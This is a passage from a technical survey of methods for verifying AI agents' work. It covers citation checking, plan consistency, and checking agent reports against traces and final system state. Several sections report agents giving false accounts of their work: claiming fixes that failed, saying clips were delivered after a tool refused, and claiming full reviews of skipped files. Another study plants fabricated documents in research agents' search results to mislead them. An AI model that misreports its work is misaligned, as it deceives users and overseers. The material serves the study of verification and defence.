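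The evidence that cheap judges can compete comes from a single, deliberately difficult document. GPT-5-mini ranked first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, but both were among the six models that proposed the labels. On the disputed cases, where a person decided the label, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Claude Opus 4.6 on support. These results don't suggest that a judge that costs 49 times as much is much better at checking citations.

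### Claims that are only partly supported

A yes/no verdict on whether a source supports a sentence works badly when the sentence makes several claims. Suppose a report states that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, and cites one page for the year and another for the money. Neither page supports the whole sentence alone, but together they do. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, handles this with a checking prompt that splits the sentence into separate claims and compares them with the cited pages, both individually and together.

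Splitting doesn't help if the whole sentence is slightly too strong. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In their example, a report concludes that generating images from discrete tokens looks more promising than an approach built around the image generator Stable Diffusion. One of the cited papers reports that human raters preferred a token-based model to a version of Stable Diffusion, but a table in the same paper shows the token-based model doing worse on an automatic test. A checker that found only the first result would pass the claim.

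To find such cases, one agent searches all the cited documents for evidence supporting a claim, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A third step groups the findings by topic, so results about the same question appear side by side. A language model then scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 means the claim is materially stronger than its evidence.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of questions. Depending on the set, 23% to 32% of claims by GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The researchers think reading so few of the cited pages contributes to smoothing, but Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least, so unopened pages can't explain much of the difference between systems.

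### When the cited page isn't enough

A claim can match its source and still be wrong if the source is outdated, disputed or poorly chosen from the available evidence. Some claims have no citation, often because the agent combined several documents to reach them. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the full chain from a claim to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source.

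Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a verifier called DeepFact-Eval that checks claims against the wider literature. It first reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context, then proceeds in rounds:

1. It writes several search queries, chosen to cover different parts of the relevant literature.
2. It retrieves documents and summarises them.
3. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
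4. If the evidence is sufficient or the budget has run out, it gives a verdict with reasons. Otherwise it starts another round.

A lite version checks five or ten related claims together, so that they share searches and documents.

The researchers tested verifiers on 621 claims from 15 research reports. The table shows results with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. The paper doesn't list false-acceptance rates, so the values here are estimates derived from its accuracy, precision and recall.

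| Verifier | Accuracy | False rejection | False acceptance | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 25% | $1.16 |
| Lite, groups of 5 | 77.9% | 12% | about 40% | $0.30 |
| Lite, groups of 10 | 76.3% | 11% | about 45% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 80% | $0.18 |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | about 40% | negligible |

In the published version of their paper, Huang and colleagues report that DeepFact-Eval beats FIRE, the best of the older fact-checkers, by 24.9 percentage points, and GPT-Researcher, a general research agent they adapted for checking, by 14.3. The older fact-checkers search the web and compare a claim with short snippets. Snippets rarely contain everything needed to support a technical claim, so FIRE rejects many sound ones. GPT-Researcher accepts almost any claim that resembles what it finds.

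Checking claims in groups loses some accuracy, which Huang and colleagues describe as minor. Nearly all of the loss comes from accepting more unsupported claims, which is usually the more harmful mistake. A developer would have to weigh that against the price. Checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $230 with the full version and $42 in groups of ten.

A verifier needs to open the cited page to catch a wrong-source citation, even if it also searches more widely. If a plan credits a correct delivery time to the wrong sheet, a search of all the sheets will find support for the figure, and a verifier that checks only whether the figure is right will miss the error.

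### How reliable are the labels?

All of these scores depend on someone knowing which claims are supported. To test this, Huang and colleagues had specialists with PhD-level expertise check reports on questions from their own fields. The claims included 143 hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these false by altering real sentences from the reports, and the other 23 were true.

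The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. They made 56 mistakes, and just 23 of the claims were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 false ones.

The researchers then used the specialists as auditors instead, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. A verifier checks the claims, and wherever it disagrees with the current label it has to submit its evidence. The auditor compares this with the reasons for the existing label and decides which is stronger. Only after the labels have changed does the verifier receive its score. With a stronger verifier in each round, the specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. (The often-quoted "four rounds" include the first one, in which they worked alone.)

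They didn't simply copy the verifier. In the first audit round, they corrected a mistake after seeing a correct verdict in 22.4% of cases and kept a correct answer despite a wrong verdict in 13.3%. A wrong verdict misled them in only 2.8%.

The 60.8% means that a single pass by one expert is weak evidence on difficult claims, and that when a good verifier disagrees with a label, the verifier may be right. It doesn't mean that 40% of the labels in other benchmarks are wrong, because most of the test claims were designed to be false and hard to spot. On SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after people re-examined the labels it disagreed with. That correction favours the verifier, because nobody re-examined the cases where the verifier and the label agreed but might both have been wrong.

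Audited labels have a similar weakness. DeepFact-Eval supplied the challenges in two of the three audit rounds and then came first on the resulting benchmark. Some of its lead may come from labels that reflect how it searches. Huang and colleagues recognise this risk and plan for experts to re-check the labels whenever updates have changed more than 5% of them.

### Checking sources during the reasoning

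A check on the finished text comes too late to stop a wrong source from influencing later steps. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) instead checks each step during reasoning, for questions that require linking facts from several passages. The model has to write each step as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (supplier B, delivers in, 4 days). A separate verifier looks for that relation in the passages before the model may continue. If the model wrote (supplier A, delivers in, 4 days) instead, the verifier would find no support, explain the problem and suggest a correction.

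Across five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 76.7% without checks to 85.6% with a separate verifier. Accuracy was only 75.2% when the models checked their own steps, so the gain depends on the verifier being separate. Telling the model how to fix a step helped more than telling it what was wrong. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained only about 3 percentage points when tested on 300 questions each.

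These figures measure correct answers, not correct sources. The researchers had also removed questions whose answers they couldn't reach through a chain of such triples, so the remaining questions probably suit the method well. In another test, they removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to notice the gap and write a search query. Using the passages this query found raised accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8%.

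Legal work needs this kind of check because a judgment can fail on appeal if it rests on the wrong statute, even when its outcome is right. In an example from *LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a man asks whether he can reclaim child support after learning that he isn't the father. A model answers yes and cites Article 985 of China's Civil Code, which matches the keywords "unjust enrichment". The answer is right, but the correct basis is Article 122.

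LawThinker is a legal agent that must run a verification step after every search. One tool fetches the official text of a cited article from a database of 55,347 provisions, which exposes invented or misquoted statutes. This check wouldn't catch the mistake above, because Article 985 exists. A second tool therefore uses a language model to judge whether the article applies to the facts of the case.

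Yang and colleagues report that LawThinker scored 24% higher overall than the same model without tools, but little of that improvement was in citations. In simulated civil trials, LawThinker scored 23.2 for citing the right law, against 21.2 for a comparable search agent without the verification step and 17.3 for the model alone. In criminal trials, the scores were 40.4, 39.5 and 33.9. The larger gains were in following the required format and procedure. Deciding whether a statute applies remains hard, although its text is easy to look up.

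### False documents that pass every citation check

If an agent finds a false document and reports it accurately, the link opens and the page is on topic and supports the claim. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often such documents mislead agents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. Five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five identified as misleading. After manual screening, 5,933 remained.

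They then added these documents to the search results of two research agents, each running on three different models. No report adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did with a single misleading one. Adding more made little difference. In a separate test of timing, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the misleading material was there from the start, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the report. Documents that looked like academic papers were more persuasive than social media posts (61.0% against 37.5%).

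The researchers discarded any document that a verifier failed to flag, so the verifiers' perfect record doesn't measure their skill. But the three models that ran the research agents were also among the five verifiers. The same model could identify a document as misleading when that was its only task, and still rely on it while writing a report.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the agents, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports. Telling the agent to verify evidence as it worked reduced this to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check each claim in the finished report reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences brought the rate to 15% with the best model but 62% with the worst, which was slightly higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find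 the false document again and take it as confirmation.

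## How are contradictions between steps caught?

A verifier can check a citation against the document it names, but a step that contradicts another does not identify the other step. Step 5 of the chair plan orders 200 chairs without referring to step 4, which sets attendance at 250. Comparing every pair of steps in a fifty-step plan takes 1,225 comparisons and can still miss contradictions that involve three steps. For example, a plan might set a budget of $10,000, spend $8,000 on chairs and spend $3,000 on a tent. Any two of these steps are compatible, but the three together are not. Checking every group of three steps in a fifty-step plan would take 19,600 checks.

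Most comparisons between steps are wasted effort because the steps are unrelated. Conflicts tend to involve a few values that several steps share, such as a date, a headcount or a budget. A verifier that tracks those values can skip nearly all the other comparisons.

### Following values through a graph

A dependency graph records what each step takes in and what it produces, with an arrow from the step that produces a value to every step that uses it. For the chair plan, it might look like this:

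| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sheets A and B | Prices and delivery times |
| 2 | Event date | Requirement: cheapest chairs that arrive in time |
| 3 | Delivery times and prices (1), requirement (2) | Supplier: A |
| 4 | Nothing | Attendance: 250 |
| 5 | Price (1), supplier (3), attendance (4) | Order: 200 chairs, $8,000 |

This graph has five arrows to check, compared with ten pairs of steps. The saving grows with the length of the plan. If each step in a fifty-step plan uses two earlier results, a verifier checks about 100 arrows instead of 1,225 pairs. The graph also helps with the budget example, because a verifier can find every step that draws on the budget and add up the costs.

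The arrow from step 4 to step 5 is difficult to draw because step 5 never mentions attendance. A program that recorded only explicit references would miss it, though it could still give a useful hint by warning that no step uses the attendance figure. A person or a model has to supply the knowledge that a chair order depends on the number of guests. Even then, comparing 250 with 200 doesn't show which number is wrong.

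### Small questions about each claim

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NCV*, replace one large question about a whole solution with many small ones. Their method, node-wise consistency verification, needs no training:

1. Split each step into single claims, called nodes. Many steps contain only one.
2. Arrange the nodes in a graph if the dependencies are clear, or in a simple chain if they aren't.
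3. Show a language model the problem, the nodes that have already passed and one new node. Ask whether the new node is correct, and limit the answer to four tokens.
4. Ask three times and take the majority answer. A stricter version rejects the node after a single "incorrect".
5. Stop at the first node that fails and report which step it came from.

In the chair plan, the model would have to judge "order 200 chairs" against the claims it had already accepted, including "attendance is 250." The method would flag step 5 even if the mistake were in step 4, because it always flags the later claim.

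The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B on ProcessBench.

| Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| One written check of the whole solution | 45.2 | 177 |
| Eight written checks, majority vote | 49.3 | 1,619 |
| Three short answers per node | 61.4 | 28 |
| Written checks of each node | 69.0 | not given |

The 28 tokens almost certainly count only the model's output. Each question repeats the problem and the accepted nodes, so the model reads far more text than it would in a single check. The paper's main results list 69.0 for the short answers, but in its ablation that is the score for the written checks, so 61.4 is the safer figure.

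Most of the advantage disappears with larger models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3 with the node method and 61.2 with eight votes, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 with both. The 32-billion-parameter model's gain also comes partly from judging solutions more strictly. On the hardest problems, it located 56% of errors, up from 24% with eight votes, but accepted 68% of sound solutions, down from 93%. ProcessBench mixes all kinds of mathematical errors, so these scores don't measure how many contradictions the method finds.

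### Scoring the whole graph

The plan verifier of Hao and colleagues needs no questions at all, because a small neural network scores the graph directly. For a link from step u to step v, one of its inputs measures whether the tools fit together:

compat(u, v) = |out(u) ∩ in(v)| / max(|in(v)|, 1),

where out(u) is the set of data types that the first tool produces and in(v) is the set that the second accepts. Other inputs record how often one tool follows another in correct plans, whether such plans usually have a step in between, and how well the text of a step matches its tool. The network has three layers, and each layer passes information one arrow further in both directions. A step's risk score can therefore reflect steps up to three arrows away.

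The network's training data includes faulty plans made by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting steps or merging several steps into one. Only faults that left the data types compatible were kept, so the network had to learn more than a type check. When a plan gets a low score, a language model may replace tools at risky steps or insert steps at risky links. The system keeps the new plan only if its score is higher.

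The table shows how often GPT-4o's plans exactly matched the reference plan on four sets of tasks, before and after one round of revision.

| Revision | HuggingFace | Multimedia | DailyLife | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| Model revises its own plan | 31.2% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| Rules check each link | 34.8% | 51.6% | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| Graph network | 43.8% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

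The graph matters a great deal. When Hao and colleagues used a network that couldn't pass information along the graph's arrows, exact matches on HuggingFace fell to 33.0%, slightly worse than with no revision. But these figures measure the plans after repair, so they don't give a detection rate.

This network would probably miss the conflict in the chair plan. It was trained on examples of wrong tools and missing steps, and the chair plan has neither. A headcount and an order quantity are both numbers, so the link between them appears valid.

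### Rules that run before any model

Ordinary code can find some mechanical faults in a plan. In *VReAct*, a design for agents that answer questions by searching documents, Afoud and Wu (2026) run eleven rules on a plan before any model judges it. Nine apply to every plan. They reject a plan that the program can't parse, that has the wrong length, that repeats a sub-task or that names a tool the agent doesn't have. They also reject steps that refer to themselves, to a later step or to a step that doesn't exist, and check that the plan has a proper final step and states what type of result each step should return. The other two apply only to arithmetic questions.

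These rules take almost no compute, but a plan can pass them all and still have steps that don't fit together. In one example, the task was to find the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a continent. Step 2 of the plan was to find a person, and step 3 was to find who had explored "the region in the result of subtask 2". Every reference pointed to a real step, so the plan passed. The agent found the wrong navigator and then went on to Captain Cook. A rule that compared the type step 2 returns (a person) with the type step 3 needs (a region) would have caught the error. Afoud and Wu propose this rule but haven't built it.

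The pilot study of these rules is too small to show how much they help. It covered five questions in 47 runs with a small model. The agent with checks on its answers but no planner got eight of ten runs right, while the agents without any checks got none. However, the checked agents also had a safeguard against repeating the same action, which may account for much of the difference. Of the twelve runs that carried out a plan that had passed the rules, only one reached the right answer, partly because the plan divided a limited number of actions among too many sub-tasks. When a model judge was added, it rejected all five plans it was given, usually because the plan didn't guarantee what a search would find, which is impossible to guarantee in advance.

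Code can also check claims while a model is still writing. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) extract each equation from a mathematical solution as it appears and test it numerically, which takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time. If the two sides differ, the system deletes whatever the model wrote after that step, adds a note giving the two values and lets the model continue. This raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and increased the number of tokens they wrote by only 6% to 7%.

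The checker tests each equation separately from the problem and the earlier steps. In the chair plan, it would confirm only that 200 × $40 = $8,000. It skips assignments such as "attendance = 250" because a calculation can't prove them false. To catch conflicts between steps, a similar program would have to store those assignments and compare later values with them. This should be just as fast, provided the program can identify which values refer to the same thing.

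### Plans in a formal language

Planning researchers solved this problem long ago for plans written in a formal language such as PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Each action a has a list of preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before it starts. It also has effects: facts it makes true, add(a), and facts it makes false, del(a). A checking program starts with the set S of facts that are true at the outset. For each action in turn, it tests whether

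pre(a) ⊆ S,

and if so, updates the set:

S ← (S \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The plan is valid if every test passes and the final set contains the goal. Suppose step 3 locks the hall and step 40 carries chairs into it. Locking the hall removes the fact "the hall is open" from S, so the program stops at step 40, which needs that fact. The program never has to compare the two steps, because S carries forward every earlier change. One pass through the plan finds every conflict that the formal description covers. VAL is a well-known program of this kind.

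The guarantee covers only what the description states. The program would reject the order for 200 chairs if the ordering action required at least as many chairs as guests, but it would accept the order if whoever wrote the description forgot that condition. It would also accept a delivery time of 4 days if someone had entered it as a fact. Most plans by language models are in ordinary prose, so a person or a model has to translate them first, and the translation can introduce or remove errors.

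In early tests, language models seemed a poor substitute for such programs. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that models were poor critics of their own plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that the model suggest plans, external checkers test them, and the model revise them using the checkers' feedback.

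### Judges that send plans back

Later results are more favourable to models as critics, at least when one model looks for specific faults and another fixes them. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues tested this on household tasks such as making coffee. A judge model reads the goal and the list of actions, identifies actions to remove or add, and gives a reason for each. A planner model then rewrites the list, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds.

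The researchers labelled 1,408 actions by hand. The table shows each judge's results alone and after revision. The ranges cover four different planners.

| Judge | Recall alone | Recall with revision | Precision alone | Precision with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 85–90% | 93% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 62–68% | 100% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 84–89% | 90% | 96–99% |
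| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 75–81% | 85% | 89–93% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | not tested | 71% | not tested |

In the table, DeepSeek-R1's recall did not improve and o4-mini became less precise, which contradicts the 2025 paper's claim of a consistent 5% to 10% gain in recall with no loss of precision. All four judges still found far more faults than the fixed rules did.

The faults include useless and missing actions as well as contradictions. The judges did worst on faults that depend on distant steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. After three rounds, the judge found no further faults in 96.5% of the plans, but faults between distant steps could easily remain.

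These results don't overturn the 2024 finding, because the original plans came from human demonstrations and the judges weren't criticising their own work. In the comparison by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's plans got worse on all four sets of tasks when it revised them without an outside diagnosis. On DailyLife, exact matches fell from 72.8% to 48.2%.

A repair can also create a new conflict, because other steps may depend on the one that changed. The annotation guidelines in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) therefore have people repair individual steps first, then make the whole plan coherent while keeping its dependency graph valid.

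### Expected and observed results

A formal plan predicts the exact effect of each action. A model can make a similar prediction in ordinary words, and a verifier can compare it with what happens. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called expectation-observation consistency verification (EOCV), which uses this comparison to let an agent plan up to five actions at a time. The model writes the expected result of each action, and if a result doesn't match, the agent discards the remaining actions and makes a new plan. The agent skips the comparison for actions meant to gather information, such as looking into a drawer, because the model can't predict what they will reveal.

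In one example, an agent tries to put a glass cup into an oven and predicts that the cup will end up inside. The environment reports that the oven is closed. With the check, the agent stops and makes a new plan instead of turning on the empty oven and waiting.

On average, agents with this check did about as well as agents that decide on one action at a time, and their token costs were 29% to 35% lower. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, they succeeded on 88.6% of tasks, compared with 88.8% for agents that decide on one action at a time and 83.6% for agents that decide on batches of actions without the check.

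When the environment replies in text, a program can simply measure how similar the expected and actual sentences are. This check made almost no mistakes on 600 human-labelled pairs. Images are harder to check. A model that compared expectations with pictures was right in 87% of "easy" cases, where the action had failed and nothing had changed, and in 65% of "hard" cases, where the action had gone through.

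Those two figures measure different kinds of mistake. Zhu and colleagues' precision and recall for the same 300 pairs imply that all 232 easy cases were mismatches and all 68 hard cases were matches. So the model missed 13% of the mismatches and raised a false alarm on 35% of the matches. The sample apparently contains no action that went through but had the wrong effect, which is the kind of mismatch a careful verifier would most need to catch.

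### Asking directly about contradictions

A model may overlook a contradiction while solving a problem but find it when asked to look for one. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with 91 cases about US income tax. Sadowski and Chudziak made 108 contradictory versions by inserting a sentence that conflicts with a stated fact. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes both jointly and separately in the same year.

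Six models first had to calculate the tax, or return nothing if the facts didn't determine it. The four that were accurate on the original cases returned nothing for only 0% to 15% of the contradictory ones. For 63% to 76%, they gave the answer to the original version, as if the extra sentence weren't there. In a separate call, the same six models then judged whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. Across all six, they labelled 77% of the contradictory cases correctly.

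Solving the problem several times was much less effective. The four accurate models gave conflicting answers across three attempts in only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases. If a model uses the same one of two conflicting facts each time, its answers agree and the conflict goes undetected. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages repeated solving, because most of the models ran with settings that minimize random variation.

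The separate call works only as a narrow test for contradictions. It wrongly reported a contradiction in 2.5% of the original cases, but it reported missing information in 80% of them, so stopping the system at every reported problem would block most sound cases. The call was also much better at finding strict conflicts. The four accurate models found 95% to 97% of conflicts about filing status, but only 30% to 59% of those between having a child and having "no dependents". Both can be true under tax law, so some of these apparent misses were probably correct.

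A benchmark from November 2026 seems to show the opposite. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid gave 16 open models chains of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C". When there was no contradiction, all seven instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, followed chains of 128 rules without a mistake. The researchers then added a statement that contradicted one of the intermediate results in a chain of five rules, so the correct label was "Indeterminate". Six of the seven instruction-tuned models never gave that label, and the seventh gave it once in 320 trials. The nine reasoning models gave it in 8% to 73% of trials.

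The difference in task probably explains much of the gap between 77% and zero. The models in the logic test had to answer a question, and nobody asked them whether the rules were consistent. The tax models also overlooked most contradictions when they had to answer a question. The logic prompt offered "Indeterminate" as an answer but didn't tell the models to use it when rules conflict. "True" is defensible because contradictory premises imply every conclusion in classical logic. The logic test was also harder in one respect, since a model had to apply two rules before the conflict appeared, while the tax cases stated both facts outright. The models differed too. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask the same 16 models directly whether the rules conflict.

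The tax study suggests using a separate model call to check a plan only for conflicts between steps. This is an extrapolation, because the contradictions in the study were between facts given to the model, not between steps it had written. The same model also solved the problems and checked for contradictions, so both calls may miss the same errors.

### How well people agree

Some disputes about consistency have no clear answer even for people. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied agents that write a plan and then act. Two annotators read 100 records of such agents doing household tasks and judged whether each had kept to its plan. They agreed on 71%, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

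κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.35, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the records.

People can disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. If the plan is to search three cupboards and the agent finds the mug in the first and stops, one person might say it followed the plan and another that it skipped two steps.

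Oota and colleagues also wrote a program that passes a run only if the agent carried out every step the program could match, in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between. Depending on the model and the type of task, 12% to 68% of runs passed. Longer plans passed less often, partly because they have more steps to miss. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each step in order, it will complete a four-step plan 41% of the time and a seven-step plan only 21% of the time. The program's kappa with the two annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, almost as high as the annotators' kappa with each other. A better program could hardly score much higher against these labels until people agree on what counts as following a plan.

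## How can a verifier check a plan against what the agent did?

An agent can fail to carry out a sound plan. Suppose the organiser corrects the chair plan to 250 chairs from supplier B at $46 each, and an agent reports, "Done. 250 chairs ordered for $11,500." The report matches the plan and sheet B, and the arithmetic is right, but the order may not exist.

### Why a report isn't enough

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a coding agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine was skipping every instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, so checking that the edit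 existed would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of the work that preceded them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. A report can misdescribe one detail of a successful job, so this figure doesn't measure how often the work failed. But agents that fail often report success. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), agents ended 35 of 45 failed runs with a report, and in all 35 they claimed to have verified every requirement.

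A verifier can avoid many false completions with a simple check of the result. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether a task was complete. In 56 runs, accepting the agent's own report led to 21 false completions, while reading the system's state at the time of the report led to one.

Yang, He and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the trace. It scored 93% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given the same records but only a general request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's instructions list typical problems, such as crediting a result to the wrong test. The researchers drew that list from other conversations in the same collection, so the advantage may be smaller on other collections.

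### What the final state and the trace show

The final state consists of the files, databases and accounts as the agent left them. It answers different questions from the trace.

| Question | Final state | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Does an order for 250 chairs exist? | Shows the order, if there is one | Shows the attempt and the supplier's reply |
| Did the agent open sheet B before choosing? | Usually shows nothing | Shows whether and when it opened the file |
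| Did it first order from supplier A and then cancel? | May show only the final order | Shows both actions |
| Did it report a failed payment honestly? | Shows that no payment went through | Shows the error and the agent's message |

When a verifier can check both the conversation and the final state, the final state is usually harder to fake. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes a checking program for each task. Their rule is that the program should favor the final state, because an agent can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything. In one customer-service task, a program written without the rule accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database had no record of an identity check. The program written with the rule rejected the run.

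The evidence in a trace also varies in quality. A tool's reply comes from the environment, but messages from the agent and any sub-agents are only claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 sometimes passes on sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

However, the final state doesn't always show whether an agent did the work or reported it truthfully. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool refused. In one run the agent admitted the problem, and in the other it told the user it had delivered the clips. The automatic verifier read only the final state and gave both runs full reward. Reading also leaves little evidence in the final state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped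 files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

### How Sauron gathers evidence

Sauron, the verifier built by Sanayei and colleagues, reads both sources. It needs a list of criteria, which a developer could derive from a plan, such as "the agent opened sheet B before choosing a supplier". It then works in five steps:

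1. A small model sorts the criteria into groups of up to 12 that probably need the same evidence. It also writes a short guide to where that evidence might be, which later steps may not cite as proof.
2. An investigator model takes each group and queries the trace and the final state. It never receives either in full. A broad query might find where account data appears, and a narrower one then retrieves a single balance. No reply can exceed 24,000 characters.
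3. When the investigator finds something relevant, it submits a = (x, t, ℓ), where x is a claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is the location of the source.
4. A separate part of the system retrieves the material at ℓ. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value, a program compares the two. If it needs interpretation, a model that sees only the claim and the passage decides whether the passage fully supports it. Rejected claims go back to the investigator with a reason.
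5. The investigator proposes a verdict of met or unmet for each criterion. The system accepts the verdict only if checked claims support it. If the budget runs out first, the criterion counts as unmet, with a note that evidence was missing.

In the Amazon purchases example, the investigator finds a total of $1,147 in the agent's saved report. The account data in the trace gives $1,832.48, so the totals fail the criterion that they match. Another criterion requires the agent to have consulted a particular bank account before reporting. The system checks this by comparing the positions of two events in the trace. The investigator also claims that the agent emailed the report, but the system rejects this claim because it can't retrieve the cited source.

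Claims that something never happened need more care, because a search can miss an event if it uses the wrong words. Sauron checks the complete list of recorded calls to establish that an agent never called a certain tool.

### Results on ordinary runs

The main test compared five verifiers on 100 personal-assistant runs, all by one agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 in a simulated environment. Two people judged each of the 2,586 criteria, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. About 30% of the criteria were unmet.

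Of the four older verifiers, Gandalf is an agent that inspects the files and accounts left after a run, and Archipelago compares snapshots taken before and after the run. The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model.

| Verifier | Evidence beyond the final response | F1 | Unmet criteria passed | Met criteria rejected | Cost of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and trace | 0.96 | 21 | 44 | $298 |
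| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | 60 | 64 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 131 | 557 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | 111 | 1,093 | $235 |

Agent-as-a-Judge had the same access as Sauron but marked as unmet about 60% of the criteria the agent had met. It follows a fixed sequence of steps designed for judging code, which may work poorly for personal-assistant tasks.

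Sauron's lead over Gandalf was larger on the 411 criteria about the agent's actions (0.97 against 0.90) than on those about results (0.96 against 0.93). Gandalf's 0.90 is high for a verifier that can't open the trace. It can find evidence of some actions in the final state and in the agent's final response, though the response is only as reliable as the agent.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older systems. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a channel in Gandalf for guidance about a field's conventions, which Sanayei and colleagues left empty. When Dücker and colleagues gave Autorubric the full trace in their own tests, it scored 0.934 on a different set of personal-assistant tasks, close to Gandalf's 0.955. Much of the gap between 0.65 and 0.96 in the table therefore probably comes from withholding the trace, not from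 the way Autorubric judges.

Reading the trace may not be enough to check the agent's work, because the formula in a cell or the layout of a chart may never appear there. Dücker and colleagues tested the verifiers on 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks, where the agent produces spreadsheets and slides. Autorubric, which can't open those files, fell well behind.

### Planted faults and clean controls

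Ordinary runs contain few serious failures of any one type, so Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in recorded runs. They made 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 types of alteration. Each pair has an altered run, a control without that fault, and one criterion that should distinguish the two. Some alterations removed a successful tool call or replaced its result with an error. Others added a claim about an action the agent never took, or changed a stored value so that it no longer matched the report.

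A verifier's score was how often it reached the right verdict on the altered version minus how often it got the control wrong. A verifier that rejected everything would score close to zero.

| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms on controls | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric with full trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf with full trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
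| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | $0.07 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | $0.24 |

Without the trace, Gandalf and Autorubric did slightly better than chance at best. With the trace, they still failed when the agent's report conflicted with the final state. When a stored value no longer matched the report, Sauron scored 0.90, Gandalf −0.27 and Autorubric −0.94.

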